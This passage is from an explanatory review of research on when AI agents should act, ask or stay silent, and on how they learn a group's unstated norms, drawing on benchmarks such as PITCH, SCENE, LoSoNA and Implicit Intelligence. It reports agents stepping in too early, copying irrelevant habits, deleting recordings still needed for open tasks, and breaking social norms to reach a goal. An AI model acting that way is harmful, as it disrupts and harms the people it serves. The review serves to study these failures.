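| 0.84 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.96 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Asking is best when the agent's belief is between 0.125 and 0.5, where the answer could easily change what the agent does. If the penalty for asking were more than 1.6, asking would never be worthwhile. Asking is also less useful if the manager is likely to guess.

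*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this reasoning to robots that must carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the robot's only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, these penalties imply that it should act only when at least 95% sure that the instruction is clear, refuse when less than 40% sure, and ask in between. Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, and its average penalty on household tasks was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. One alternative was a prompt that told the model the penalties and let it decide, so it seems better to calculate the threshold outside the model. In unfamiliar settings, the method's penalty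 was significantly lower in only about half the comparisons, though never significantly higher.

For messages, though, scheduled delivery is often better than asking. The agent writes the email at seven, the mail server delivers it at eight the next morning, and the manager can still cancel it overnight. Choosing the delivery time requires a forecast of when the recipient will mind least. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that made such forecasts. Users put a dollar value on being interrupted in different kinds of meeting. For periods when they were free, they set values by time of day and weekday. The system combined these values with the probability that the user would attend each meeting, and could show authorised colleagues the expected cost of an interruption now or later.

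The forecast matters because later isn't always better. If the agent delays a Friday morning message to Daniel until the evening, it will arrive during the Sabbath. The agent should send it before sunset or hold it until after nightfall on Saturday. When the agent has several things to tell him, it can combine them, as Horvitz and colleagues suggest for alerts, because one longer message usually disturbs people less than four short ones.

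### A separate gate for timing

A proactive agent can act or send a message without being asked at that moment. Language models in this role tend to step in too soon by default. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and models watched a student reason through problems. The models stepped in more often than the people did (94% of the time versus 74%) and earlier (on average about a quarter of the way through versus three quarters).

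Many researchers therefore use a gate, a separate component that decides whether to act, and let the language model write something only if the gate opens. *ProACT* (2026) does this for agents in group work. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats silence, asking, helping and acting as options in a single decision. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls this decision the activation problem and adds monitoring and deferring to the options. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

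The gate closest to Horvitz's comes from Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. It estimates the probability that a user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. The agent speaks only if

acceptance ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + need × cost of missed help)

Suppose an unwelcome offer of help does 10 units of harm, and withholding help that is needed and welcome does 2. If the user certainly needs help, the agent must be about 83% sure that its offer is welcome before making it. If the chance that the user needs help is only 50%, the agent must be about 91% sure.

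Fu and colleagues tested the gate on ProactiveBench, a set of recorded activities in coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of their small trained model's offers were unwanted, compared with about 50% for an earlier proactive agent. Much of this improvement came from a newer underlying model. Without the method, that model's rate was 27%, but it missed about a quarter of the chances to help, while the trained version missed only about 1%.

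In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a much smaller gate in front of 14 language models. The gate represents a user's activity as a network of events and files, and takes about 11 milliseconds to decide whether to call the language model and which files to point it to. On the same benchmark, it raised the F1 score (which combines how many offers were wanted and how many chances the agent took) for all 14 models, by 16.7 points on average.

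Better timing explains only a small part of that gain. When the researchers let the agent make an offer at every event but kept the rest of the system, the average score fell by 3.2 points. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gate scored 0.74 at recognising moments that called for help. It scored only 0.64 at recognising moments when any offer was unwelcome, which is the skill that would protect Elin.

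Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on how researchers run it. Without a gate, Fu and colleagues counted 73% of offers from the model Qwen3-8B as wanted, but Liu and colleagues, who used a different judge, counted only 15%. Both groups measured whether users want help with their own work, so their results can't show whether Elin wants an email from somebody else's agent. Tests in group chats, such as *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), are closer to Elin's situation because an interruption affects several people.

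A gate also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Before calibration, Fu and colleagues' adjustable threshold had an F1 score of 70, compared with 81 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. Derner estimated confidence by asking a model the same question ten times, but the answers were often identical, which made the model look certain. In two of six configurations, a gate that relied only on agreement among the answers never carried out a clear instruction.

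Fixed costs are another weakness, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Missing a chance to help usually does more harm as a deadline approaches, so an agent that accounts for this will become more willing to disturb people over the weekend as the contract falls due. If the cost of delay reaches 8 by Saturday, the threshold rises to 0.8. An agent with a belief of 0.96 would still leave Daniel alone, but one with a belief of 0.7 wouldn't, and a manager who exaggerates the urgency can remove the protection altogether. The agent could avoid much of this by looking ahead on Thursday and writing to him before the weekend.

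### When there is little to observe

The worked example treated ten silent evenings as ten independent pieces of evidence, but they are rarely independent. If the team had a slow fortnight, one cause explains all ten, and together they may be worth little more than one. Counting them as one gives a belief of 0.25 instead of 0.84. Silence can also mean that people were using a chat app the agent can't read, or that a mail server was already holding late messages. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates what an observer can see from what the situation means to the person in it. The paper's model is untested, but the distinction fits these cases well, because an agent can't tell from an empty calendar whether someone has a free afternoon or is at a funeral.

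An agent gets very few observations of each holiday. If a team that normally sends fifty emails a day sends none, the agent can tell that the day was different but not why. Suppose a team in Kuala Lumpur goes quiet for Eid al-Fitr, a movable holiday that falls about eleven days earlier each year in the common calendar. An agent that learned "nobody works on this date" would hold its messages on the wrong day the next year. To learn the right rule from one or two examples, it needs to have "Eid al-Fitr" on its list of possible explanations from the start.

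Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that norms can also die out when agents rarely see them followed. In another experiment, they gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew none of the norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties that belonged to particular roles disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers had few chances to see these duties performed, and agents that only half believed in a duty often gave up partway through, which left others even less to learn from.

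The norm against late messages resembles the ban, because an agent can watch people keep it every evening. Norms about bereavement are more like the duties, because only a death triggers the expectation that colleagues will offer condolences or take over someone's work. An agent could spend years in an office without seeing that happen.

An agent has to rely mostly on its prior for such norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply one, since they are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider acceptable. (Experiments such as *NormGym* (2026) use invented norms to test learning without this advantage.) Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, gave an assistant a similar starting point for personal preferences, because it has to act before it knows its user and early mistakes reduce the user's trust. They first trained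 it on the simulated daily routines of 1,000 invented people, then let it adapt to each real user's feedback. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. But such feedback comes too late for bereavement, where the first mistake may do most of the harm.

In Ruth's case, the agent knows the norm but doesn't know that her father has died. The same calculation works for missing facts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that messaging someone newly bereaved does 100 units of harm and delaying a message does 2, so the threshold for waiting is a probability of 0.02. If the chance that a given colleague is newly bereaved is 1 in 500, or 0.002, the agent should send the message rather than hold back every email in case someone has died.

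But Ruth's father died on Tuesday, and by Thursday evening the agent may see signs that something is wrong. Ruth usually replies within an hour, but she has been silent for two days and her meetings have disappeared from the calendar. If these signs are 40 times as probable after a death in the family as otherwise, the agent's estimate of the probability of a death rises to only about 0.07. But the expected loss from writing to her is now about 7, compared with little more than 1 for asking the manager. The agent should therefore ask the manager whether Ruth is all right before it sends anything. An agent that treated her silence only as a missing signature would send her a reminder instead.

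## Experiments on learning a group's unstated norms

The Bayesian learner in Melting Pot started with a list of possible norms that included the right ones. A language model joining a group has no such list, and usually nobody has told it that there is a norm to find. Four experiments from 2026 tested how well models learn norms under these conditions. All four concern norms in general, such as how to word a reply, and none varied the date or involved a bereavement.

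### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, set out to measure normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces, and to act on them. They wanted norms that a model couldn't already know from its training, so they wrote 48 arbitrary ones. A group might require every message to include a check mark, stay under 30 words or open with "Great question!". Ten of the norms use invented words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". These are silly rules in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense, with no material benefit to anyone. (Gillian Hadfield is an author of both papers.)

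The researchers put a newcomer into a group with two established members:

1. All three agents answer a difficult multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. The two members check whether the newcomer's latest message follows the group's norm.
3. If it does, they share their reasoning with the newcomer. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response."
4. All three revise their answers, and the check repeats over three rounds.
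5. The group moves on to the next question, for 50 questions in all. At first the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other, and later it mostly takes part.

The members were copies of GPT-5 nano. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model that got more questions right when it could read the members' reasoning, so it stood to benefit from learning the norm. Like much human disapproval, the refusal did not indicate which rule the newcomer had broken.

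In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of what it sent and received in its last ten debates. Its accuracy stalled below 0.3, well short of its accuracy in a control condition where the members always shared their reasoning. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, also rarely followed the norms when given the same kind of record.

This memory-only version is the closest of the designs to how people usually deploy agents. Its prompt may explain part of the failure. The prompt instructs the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if other agents won't engage, but it never mentions norms. A model that keeps receiving "No response." could reasonably become friendlier or explain itself at greater length, neither of which would help.

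### Four normative modules

Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members see it. The module can run on a stronger model than the newcomer does. They tried four designs:

- *Direct edit* reads transcripts of the members talking to each other and rewrites the draft to match, without ever stating a rule.
- *Infer and edit* reads the same transcripts, writes down the norm in a sentence or two, and then edits the draft to satisfy that description.
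- *Contrastive* compares the members' exchanges with those in which the newcomer met a refusal. It looks for the difference, states a rule, and revises the rule as evidence comes in.
- *Theory of mind* estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it. It combines these estimates into one rule and edits the draft to fit.

Direct edit, the crudest design, did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer and edit managed 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description undermines every edit that follows. More elaborate social reasoning hardly helped. On six of the norms, making the theory-of-mind module consider an extra layer of beliefs about beliefs raised its success rate only from 20.0% to 21.1%, while increasing model calls per debate from five to seven.

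Success also depended on the type of norm. The modules succeeded about 61% of the time when they only had to insert a symbol or phrase, 32% when they had to monitor the whole message, and 17% when a word had to appear an exact number of times. Some differences were unrelated to the rule's complexity. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed a norm to open messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same kind of norm for "zorbax" only 2% of the time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into pieces may matter as much as the norm's complexity.

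Some of the failures may also come from the modules' instructions. The contrastive module's editing prompt calls for plain text with no special characters, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The theory-of-mind prompt says to ignore differences in length, but some groups require messages of under 30 or 50 words.

### Copying habits along with the norm

Real colleagues have personal habits as well as shared norms. One always signs off with "Cheers" and another writes in lower case, but nobody minds if a newcomer does neither. Over-imitation is copying habits like these along with the norm the group enforces.

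To test whether the modules would copy irrelevant habits, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that had no effect on whether the newcomer got a reply. The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many combinations of module and model copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the group required a lightning bolt in every message. The theory-of-mind module inferred this requirement, but its rule also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also produced made-up purposes for the symbols, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists. The two modules that considered refusals still copied habits, but somewhat less than infer and edit did.

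However, copying everything isn't clearly a mistake in the debate game. The newcomer loses nothing by including a star, and leaving it out risks a refusal if the star turns out to be required.

The researchers therefore made copying harder. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the cap, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A 200-word message has room for the norm and an answer but little room for a sonnet as well, so a selective newcomer would drop the sonnet.

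Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, lost more than half of both in every design. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

The evidence for that conclusion is good but has two weaknesses. The newcomer's ordinary prompt already asked for fewer than 200 words, so the limit was not entirely new. The test also changed both the habits and how much of the word limit they used. Several of the long habits are bulleted steps, numbered steps or labelled sections, which language models often produce without any example to copy. Giving the members the same long habits but setting no limit would help separate the effect of having to fit the habits within the limit from the effect of the habits themselves.

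### Selective imitation in children

Children over-imitate too. In a typical experiment, an adult performs a pointless action before opening a box with a reward inside, and most children copy the pointless action. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that when a puppet skips the action, children often criticise it without prompting. The children seem to treat the action as part of how one ought to do the task.

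Wynn and colleagues argue that, unlike their models, children copy selectively and copy less when copying has a downside. In the study they rely on most, copying would have destroyed someone else's belongings. Other research is more mixed. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested 89 preschoolers and found that they at first copied a helpful adult and a nasty one equally. They preferred the helpful one only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task.

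In *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023) tested 97 children aged four to six, most of whom watched an adult build a platform from marshmallows and craft sticks. The adult put one more marshmallow on top and took only that one. A child who copied this exactly would go home with one marshmallow instead of five. Children who heard that the goal was to build a tower tended to finish the tower and give up the marshmallows. Those who heard that the goal was to collect marshmallows still stacked the materials first, but found their own way to collect more. Among earlier experiments in which copying had some drawback, Zhao and colleagues count five in which children copied less and two in which they didn't.

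Children adjust their copying to what they think the activity is for, though they don't reliably stop when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models in the budget test showed little sign of adjusting to the activity's purpose.

Nobody has given children or adults the debate task, so the comparison with them is loose. They might also struggle to discover that they must write "drendal" for "and" when the only feedback is silence. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* was a very small model, and the module averages come from small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The norms all concern wording and have no purpose a newcomer could reason about, and every experiment used the same set of exam-style questions. The results are fairly strong evidence that a memory of past exchanges isn't enough, and weaker evidence about how well a strong agent would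 do in a real office.

### SCENE and reactions to disapproval

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) used more realistic norms than a requirement to write "drendal". They are the kind a group chat may well have, such as a habit of meeting bad news with dark jokes. Jacniacki and Bilski work for the company Humalike, whose employees also wrote a related benchmark, LoSoNA.

Each SCENE scenario combines five ingredients:

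- an event, such as the release of exam results
- a hidden norm
- an opening for the tested model to act, such as a question addressed to it
- a type of sanction, from corrective emojis or silence to mockery or an explicit rebuke
- whether the model first sees somebody else break the norm and get sanctioned

The norms come in opposing pairs. For example, one group answers bad news with jokes and another with sympathy, so a model that is always sympathetic passes only in the second group.

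A language model writes the setting before it receives the norm, so that the setting doesn't give the norm away. It then writes private instructions for three or four other members of the chat, which Gemini 3 Flash plays. The tested model sees only the public chat. It can send a message, add a reaction or stay silent, and each episode lasts at most eight turns. (The paper counts 21,952 valid combinations of ingredients, more than the 15,288 that its own lists can produce, but the results come from a sample of 200.)

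Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models and measured how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, followed by Gemma 3 27B (72%), Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 3.1 (58%). Models backed down most often after an explicit rebuke (80%) and least often after mockery (61%), with the rate after being ignored in between. They responded better to being ignored than the AI Village agents did when their thank-you emails went unanswered, but a person ignored in a chat can see the conversation continue, which someone waiting for a reply to an email can't.

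An apology counts as backing down even if the model does the same thing again two turns later, so backing down doesn't show that the model has learned the norm. The researchers therefore also checked whether models that had seen the norm in action more often before their first breach went on to break it less. They found a modest negative correlation for Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), and none for the other four models. Differences in how easy the norms are to follow could explain some of this correlation, because a model will tend to break an easy norm late, after many demonstrations, and will rarely break it again. They can't explain all of it, because they should produce some correlation in the other four models as well.

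The opposing pairs revealed strong defaults. Across the models, compliance was 99% in groups that used first names and informal language but only 64% in groups that expected formal address, and every model showed the same bias. An agent that answers at once by default might be just as slow to adapt to a group that lets messages wait, but SCENE states that it doesn't model timing.

### LoSoNA and the effect of a hint

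*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) removes the sanctions and gives each model only one chance to reply. The model reads a group chat of 20 to 34 turns in which other members follow the hidden norm two or three times. The last message calls for an answer that will either follow the norm or break it. One group answers yes-or-no questions with a single word, another never apologises for an obvious mistake, and a third always names a risk before agreeing to a plan.

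A model could pass such a test just by writing as it normally does. To prevent this, the researchers showed each final message to Gemini 3 Pro Preview without the demonstrations and kept only the scenarios in which its reply broke the norm. They then reviewed the remaining scenarios by hand, which left 38. Low scores under ordinary prompting are therefore partly due to this selection.

The researchers tested eight models and collected three replies from each model for every combination of scenario and prompt. The scores below are the share of scenarios in which at least two of the three replies followed the norm.

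| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told that there may be a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 32% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24% | 24% |

The hint mentions a possible repeated pattern or norm without identifying it. It fixed 18 of Gemini's 24 failures and 14 of Claude Fable 5's 20, and neither model did worse in any scenario it had already passed. A gentler prompt to consider the group's tone and habits made no difference on average. During development, a blunt instruction to find similar earlier messages and imitate them could produce nearly perfect scores.

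At least two models could therefore infer the norm from two or three examples, but they usually didn't treat the examples as relevant to their own reply. This fits the earlier suspicion that agents need more help noticing that a norm applies than understanding it. It may also partly explain why the memory-only newcomer in the debates, which received no hint, failed.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores. Because the test had only 38 scenarios, most scores are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Gemini models screened the scenarios, judged the replies and took the test, which makes Gemini's gain hard to interpret, though Claude Fable 5 improved nearly as much. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. They passed 38% of the replies, while the judge passed 29%, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. They also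 rescored everything with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and the main pattern held.

A developer could easily apply this by adding a line to the system prompt saying that the people an agent writes to may have their own habits about when to send messages. But an agent told to look for patterns may find too many. LoSoNA can't measure that risk, because each scenario tests a single norm and doesn't penalize a model for copying other habits that don't conflict with it.

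### PITCH and the right moment to speak

The experiments so far scored models mainly on what they wrote. *When Should AI Chime In?* instead kept the message fixed and tested when a model would send it. For its benchmark, PITCH, 89 people held typed conversations in groups of two to four, either about a research topic or to plan a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as the price of a ticket. For each message, group members marked the ideal turn and the range of acceptable turns, or said that it should never appear. They then saw one another's answers and could change their own. This produced 1,091 judgements of 384 messages.

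These judgements come from the people the message would have interrupted, which is rare. In *ProACT*, by contrast, language models supplied most of the labels for when an agent should speak, and people reviewed 694 disputed or unclear cases.

The researchers tested 15 models. In the realistic version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to send the message now. In easier versions, it could see five turns ahead or read the whole transcript before choosing.

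| Who decides, and how | On someone's ideal turn | In someone's acceptable range | In everyone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19% | 51% | 24% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22% | 52% | 28% |
| Models, with the whole transcript | 58% | 93% | 73% |
| Outside volunteers, turn by turn | 24% | 54% | 33% |
| Random choice | 4% | 26% | 8% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's ranges overlapped.

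When models worked turn by turn, they sent 46% of the messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun and only 1% after every range had ended. Their stated reasons suggest why they sent so many early. In 93% of cases, they argued only that the message was relevant to the current topic, and in just 0.14% did they explicitly consider waiting for a better moment.

The volunteers did better than the average model, but the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, hit somebody's ideal turn 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the volunteers. The paper gives the volunteers' sample size as 192 placements in one place and 331 in another.

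Models send the message too early partly because the task treats their first yes as final. If the right moment is 20 turns away and a model has a 5% chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn, it will send the message too early in about 64% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. An agent that checks every hour whether to remind Daniel has the same problem. With a 1% chance of error at each check, it has about a 22% chance of writing to him during a 25-hour Sabbath. It would do better to decide once, on Friday, to hold the message until Saturday night.

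Participants all chose the same ideal turn for a message in only 30% of cases, although for 77% of the messages there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. After discussion, people kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the judgements they revisited. Some of the disagreement arose because a message could suit two moments. A suggestion about snacks fitted when food first came up and again when the group returned to the subject much later. The researchers kept every judgement instead of averaging them because the midpoint between two good moments may be a bad one.

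That is sensible for snacks, but it makes the main scores lenient. A message counts as well timed if it falls within one person's acceptable range, even if everyone else in the group would have found it disruptive. For a message that goes to Elin, Daniel and Ruth together, the better standard is whether it falls within everyone's acceptable range, and models working turn by turn met that standard only 24% of the time. PITCH also offers little evidence about leaving people alone altogether, because the participants wrote the messages to be useful and only 44 of the 1,091 judgements were that a message should never appear.

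### Rest days and mourning in these designs

None of these experiments tests whether a model takes the calendar into account. PITCH measures time in turns, within conversations of 15 to 25 minutes. In the debates and the group chats, the day of the week doesn't affect whether a message is right. LoSoNA comes closest, because three of its 38 scenarios involve a birthday or anniversary. But the other members are already talking about the occasion by the time the model has to reply, so it doesn't have to notice the date, and its score depends only on how it words the reply.

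The norms about bad news are closer to mourning, and they show how learning from precedent could go wrong. SCENE rewards a model for picking up a group's dark humour, and LoSoNA rewards one for offering practical help instead of sympathy. A team that jokes about failed exams may not want jokes about Ruth's father. People usually know when such a norm no longer applies, but none of the four experiments tests whether models do.

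Over-imitation would be a particular danger with condolences because an agent has few examples to learn from. Suppose it finds two old messages to a bereaved colleague. Both include an offer to take over some work, and one also includes a Bible verse. The offer may be the team's norm, but the verse is probably one person's habit. An agent that copied the verse along with the offer could send it to someone of another faith.

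In other respects the debates are harder than the real problem, because a model can't use what it learned in training, including what it knows about rest days and funerals, to work out invented norms. The results probably apply better to local customs, such as whether a team offers condolences in the group chat or privately. But unlike an office agent, the newcomer in the debates had the advantage of facing 50 questions and getting an immediate response from the members to each breach.

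Researchers could fairly easily adapt SCENE to test whether a model can learn a group's rest days. They could put dates and times on the messages, give the group an invented day of rest, such as every second Wednesday, and have the members stop replying to anyone who raises work that day. The tested model would have to learn when to stay silent without relying on any calendar it already knows.

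## Tests of agents on requirements nobody stated

The debates and group chats tested norms that a model had to pick up from the people around it. Most of the norms in the contract example are already familiar, and the difficulty is applying them during a task that never mentions them. Researchers have tested this with phone settings, household chores and questions about a colleague's whereabouts, so the evidence is about unstated requirements in general, not holidays, rest days or mourning.

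### Predicting what people find appropriate

Current models are good at predicting everyday social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or drinking water at a job interview. The ratings came from 555 people in the United States, who each scored about 40 scenarios for appropriateness from 0 to 9. Each scenario's average rating served as the group's norm. The researchers then had models predict these averages, and measured how far each model's predictions and each person's ratings were from them.

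| Model | Average error (points) | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Only the models could answer in fractions, but this made little difference. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people when limited to whole numbers.

A more serious problem is that the models predicted the average, while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing in a cinema would count as inaccurate even if she knew that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking people to guess the average too. The models' ranking against people is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but an error of under one point is still good.

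When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction, so a second model is a poor check on the first. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low.

All of this measures what a model answers when somebody asks about a norm, which the manager's request never does.

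### The gap between knowing and acting

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between what a model predicts and what it does as an agent the "knowing-doing gap". In one example, models can explain that two players should take turns in a coordination game, but fail to take turns when they play.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for social norms using 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, a model sees a room or street from a character's viewpoint and plans that character's actions. The model can reach each goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. In one scene, a lost character has to ask for directions. Some people nearby are deep in conversation, and another is free.

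The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each scene three times, changing only what the instruction mentioned.

| What the instruction mentions | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The goal and a broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The goal and the specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

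When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials. In nearly half of all goal-only trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. The same models did far better with a reminder, much as two models in LoSoNA did after a hint.

A further comparison using only Gemini 3 Pro suggests that the model mostly needed help identifying which details mattered. Adding five general norms from a large database raised the rate only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant details of the scene, without stating any rule, raised it to 67.1%, almost as high as stating the rule itself (70.4%). But nobody separately checked whether the norms from the database were relevant, and at least one of the descriptions also included an instruction to consider whether to enter somebody's bedroom.

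Some of the low scores also depend on when a task counts as finished. Without a reminder, the models never returned a mop after cleaning the floor or washed a dish after eating from it. They may have stopped because they had done what they were told to do, but a flatmate who did the same every day would still be annoying.

If the result carries over to office work, giving an agent a general instruction to be considerate would help it less than telling it that Ruth has cancelled her meetings and stopped answering email.

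Newer models differ widely in how much they need such help. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) hid logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and gave them to 25 models both with and without a stated question. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second at recovering the facts but fourteenth at working out and doing what the documents required without being told, succeeding 22% of the time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as when it was given the question. Opus's low score isn't purely a failure to notice the task, because success also required getting every fact right, and Opus succeeded only 40% of the time across all versions of the puzzles. The study tested puzzles rather than social norms, but GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that models don't have to do much worse when the task is unstated.

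### Implicit Intelligence

An implicit requirement is a condition that the user expects an agent to meet but does not state. In February 2026, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on such requirements. Both work at Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone, and each has four main parts:

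- a short request from the user
- a few apps and settings, with the actions an agent can take on them
- hidden rules about how the phone behaves, such as which settings carry over to a new device
- a list of criteria, each of which the agent either meets or doesn't

The agent sees the request and the available actions but has to look up the phone's state itself. It takes one action at a time, for up to 50 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, and GPT-5.2 grades the result.

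Sirdeshmukh (2025), in *Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World*, describes a scenario about time. The user says, "Mute my phone during my doctor's appointment this afternoon." A hasty agent goes through these steps:

1. It opens the calendar and finds the appointment, from 15:00 to 15:45.
2. It schedules Do Not Disturb for those 45 minutes.
3. The phone confirms the schedule and mentions that alarms will still sound.
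4. The agent reports that it has finished.

At 15:30 an alarm labelled "Afternoon Nap" goes off in the doctor's office. The user had probably forgotten it. The agent could have listed the alarms, or noticed the hint in the phone's confirmation and blocked alarms too.

The right answer depends on details that an agent would find only by searching. If the alarm were a reminder to take medicine, silencing it could be a mistake. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also suggest that Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may need an exception for emergency contacts, so an agent that silences everything could fail too.

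GPT-5.2-pro, the best model in the paper, passed 48.3% of scenarios by meeting every criterion, and it met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. The second figure overstates how well it handled implicit requirements, because some criteria cover only what the user explicitly asked for. Gemma 3n E4B, the weakest model, passed 4.9% of scenarios and met 37.8% of the criteria on average. In the scenarios GPT-5.2-pro did not pass, it met about 47% of the criteria, which is not far above Gemma's average across all scenarios.

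Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, a leaderboard dated March 2026, adds later models on the same scenarios. The table shows a selection at their standard settings.

| Model | All criteria met | Criteria met on average | Steps per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 74.8% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9% | 69.4% | 4.5 |
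| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.4% | 68.7% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 58.6% | 4.0 |

Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored well below GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases the newer model also took fewer steps, possibly because it checked less before acting. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the scores, since Gemma 3n E4B took 5.1.

Most of these scores are uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. DeepSeek R1's score also rose from 22.4% in the paper to 34.6% on the leaderboard, and Labelbox doesn't explain why. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The leaderboard includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5, and its scores are a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026.

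### Failing to look for context

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model met some criteria but not all. They focused on cases where the agent could have found the missing information and identified three recurring failures.

The mistake most relevant to message timing is acting without first checking the situation. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, but the lecture was playing on an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Eight models made this kind of mistake, in 73% of the scenarios that involved playing something on another device. Gemini 3 Flash got the captions right by first checking where the sound was going.

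Agents also fail by setting up only part of a feature. When two people share a pair of earphones, the phone has to mix both channels into each earphone and balance the volume between them. Agents mixed the channels 89% of the time but balanced the volume only 11%.

Agents also failed to undo temporary changes. When asked to reduce on-screen motion for an editing session, they changed the setting for the whole phone and made no plan to change it back, even though the calendar showed when the session would end. An office agent could make the same mistake by pausing all messages to Ruth and never resuming them.

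A stronger model can miss an unstated requirement that a weaker one catches. In a case that Labelbox describes, a user wanted to delete old interview recordings. Four recordings were past the 90-day limit, but two were attached to unfinished tasks. Gemini 3 Flash checked the task list and kept those two. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which have much higher overall scores, considered only the dates and deleted all four.

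More reasoning did not reliably help either. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave six models a larger thinking budget, the models' pass rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points. This is unsurprising if the main problem is missing information, because an agent can't deduce that an alarm is set for 15:30 without opening the list of alarms.

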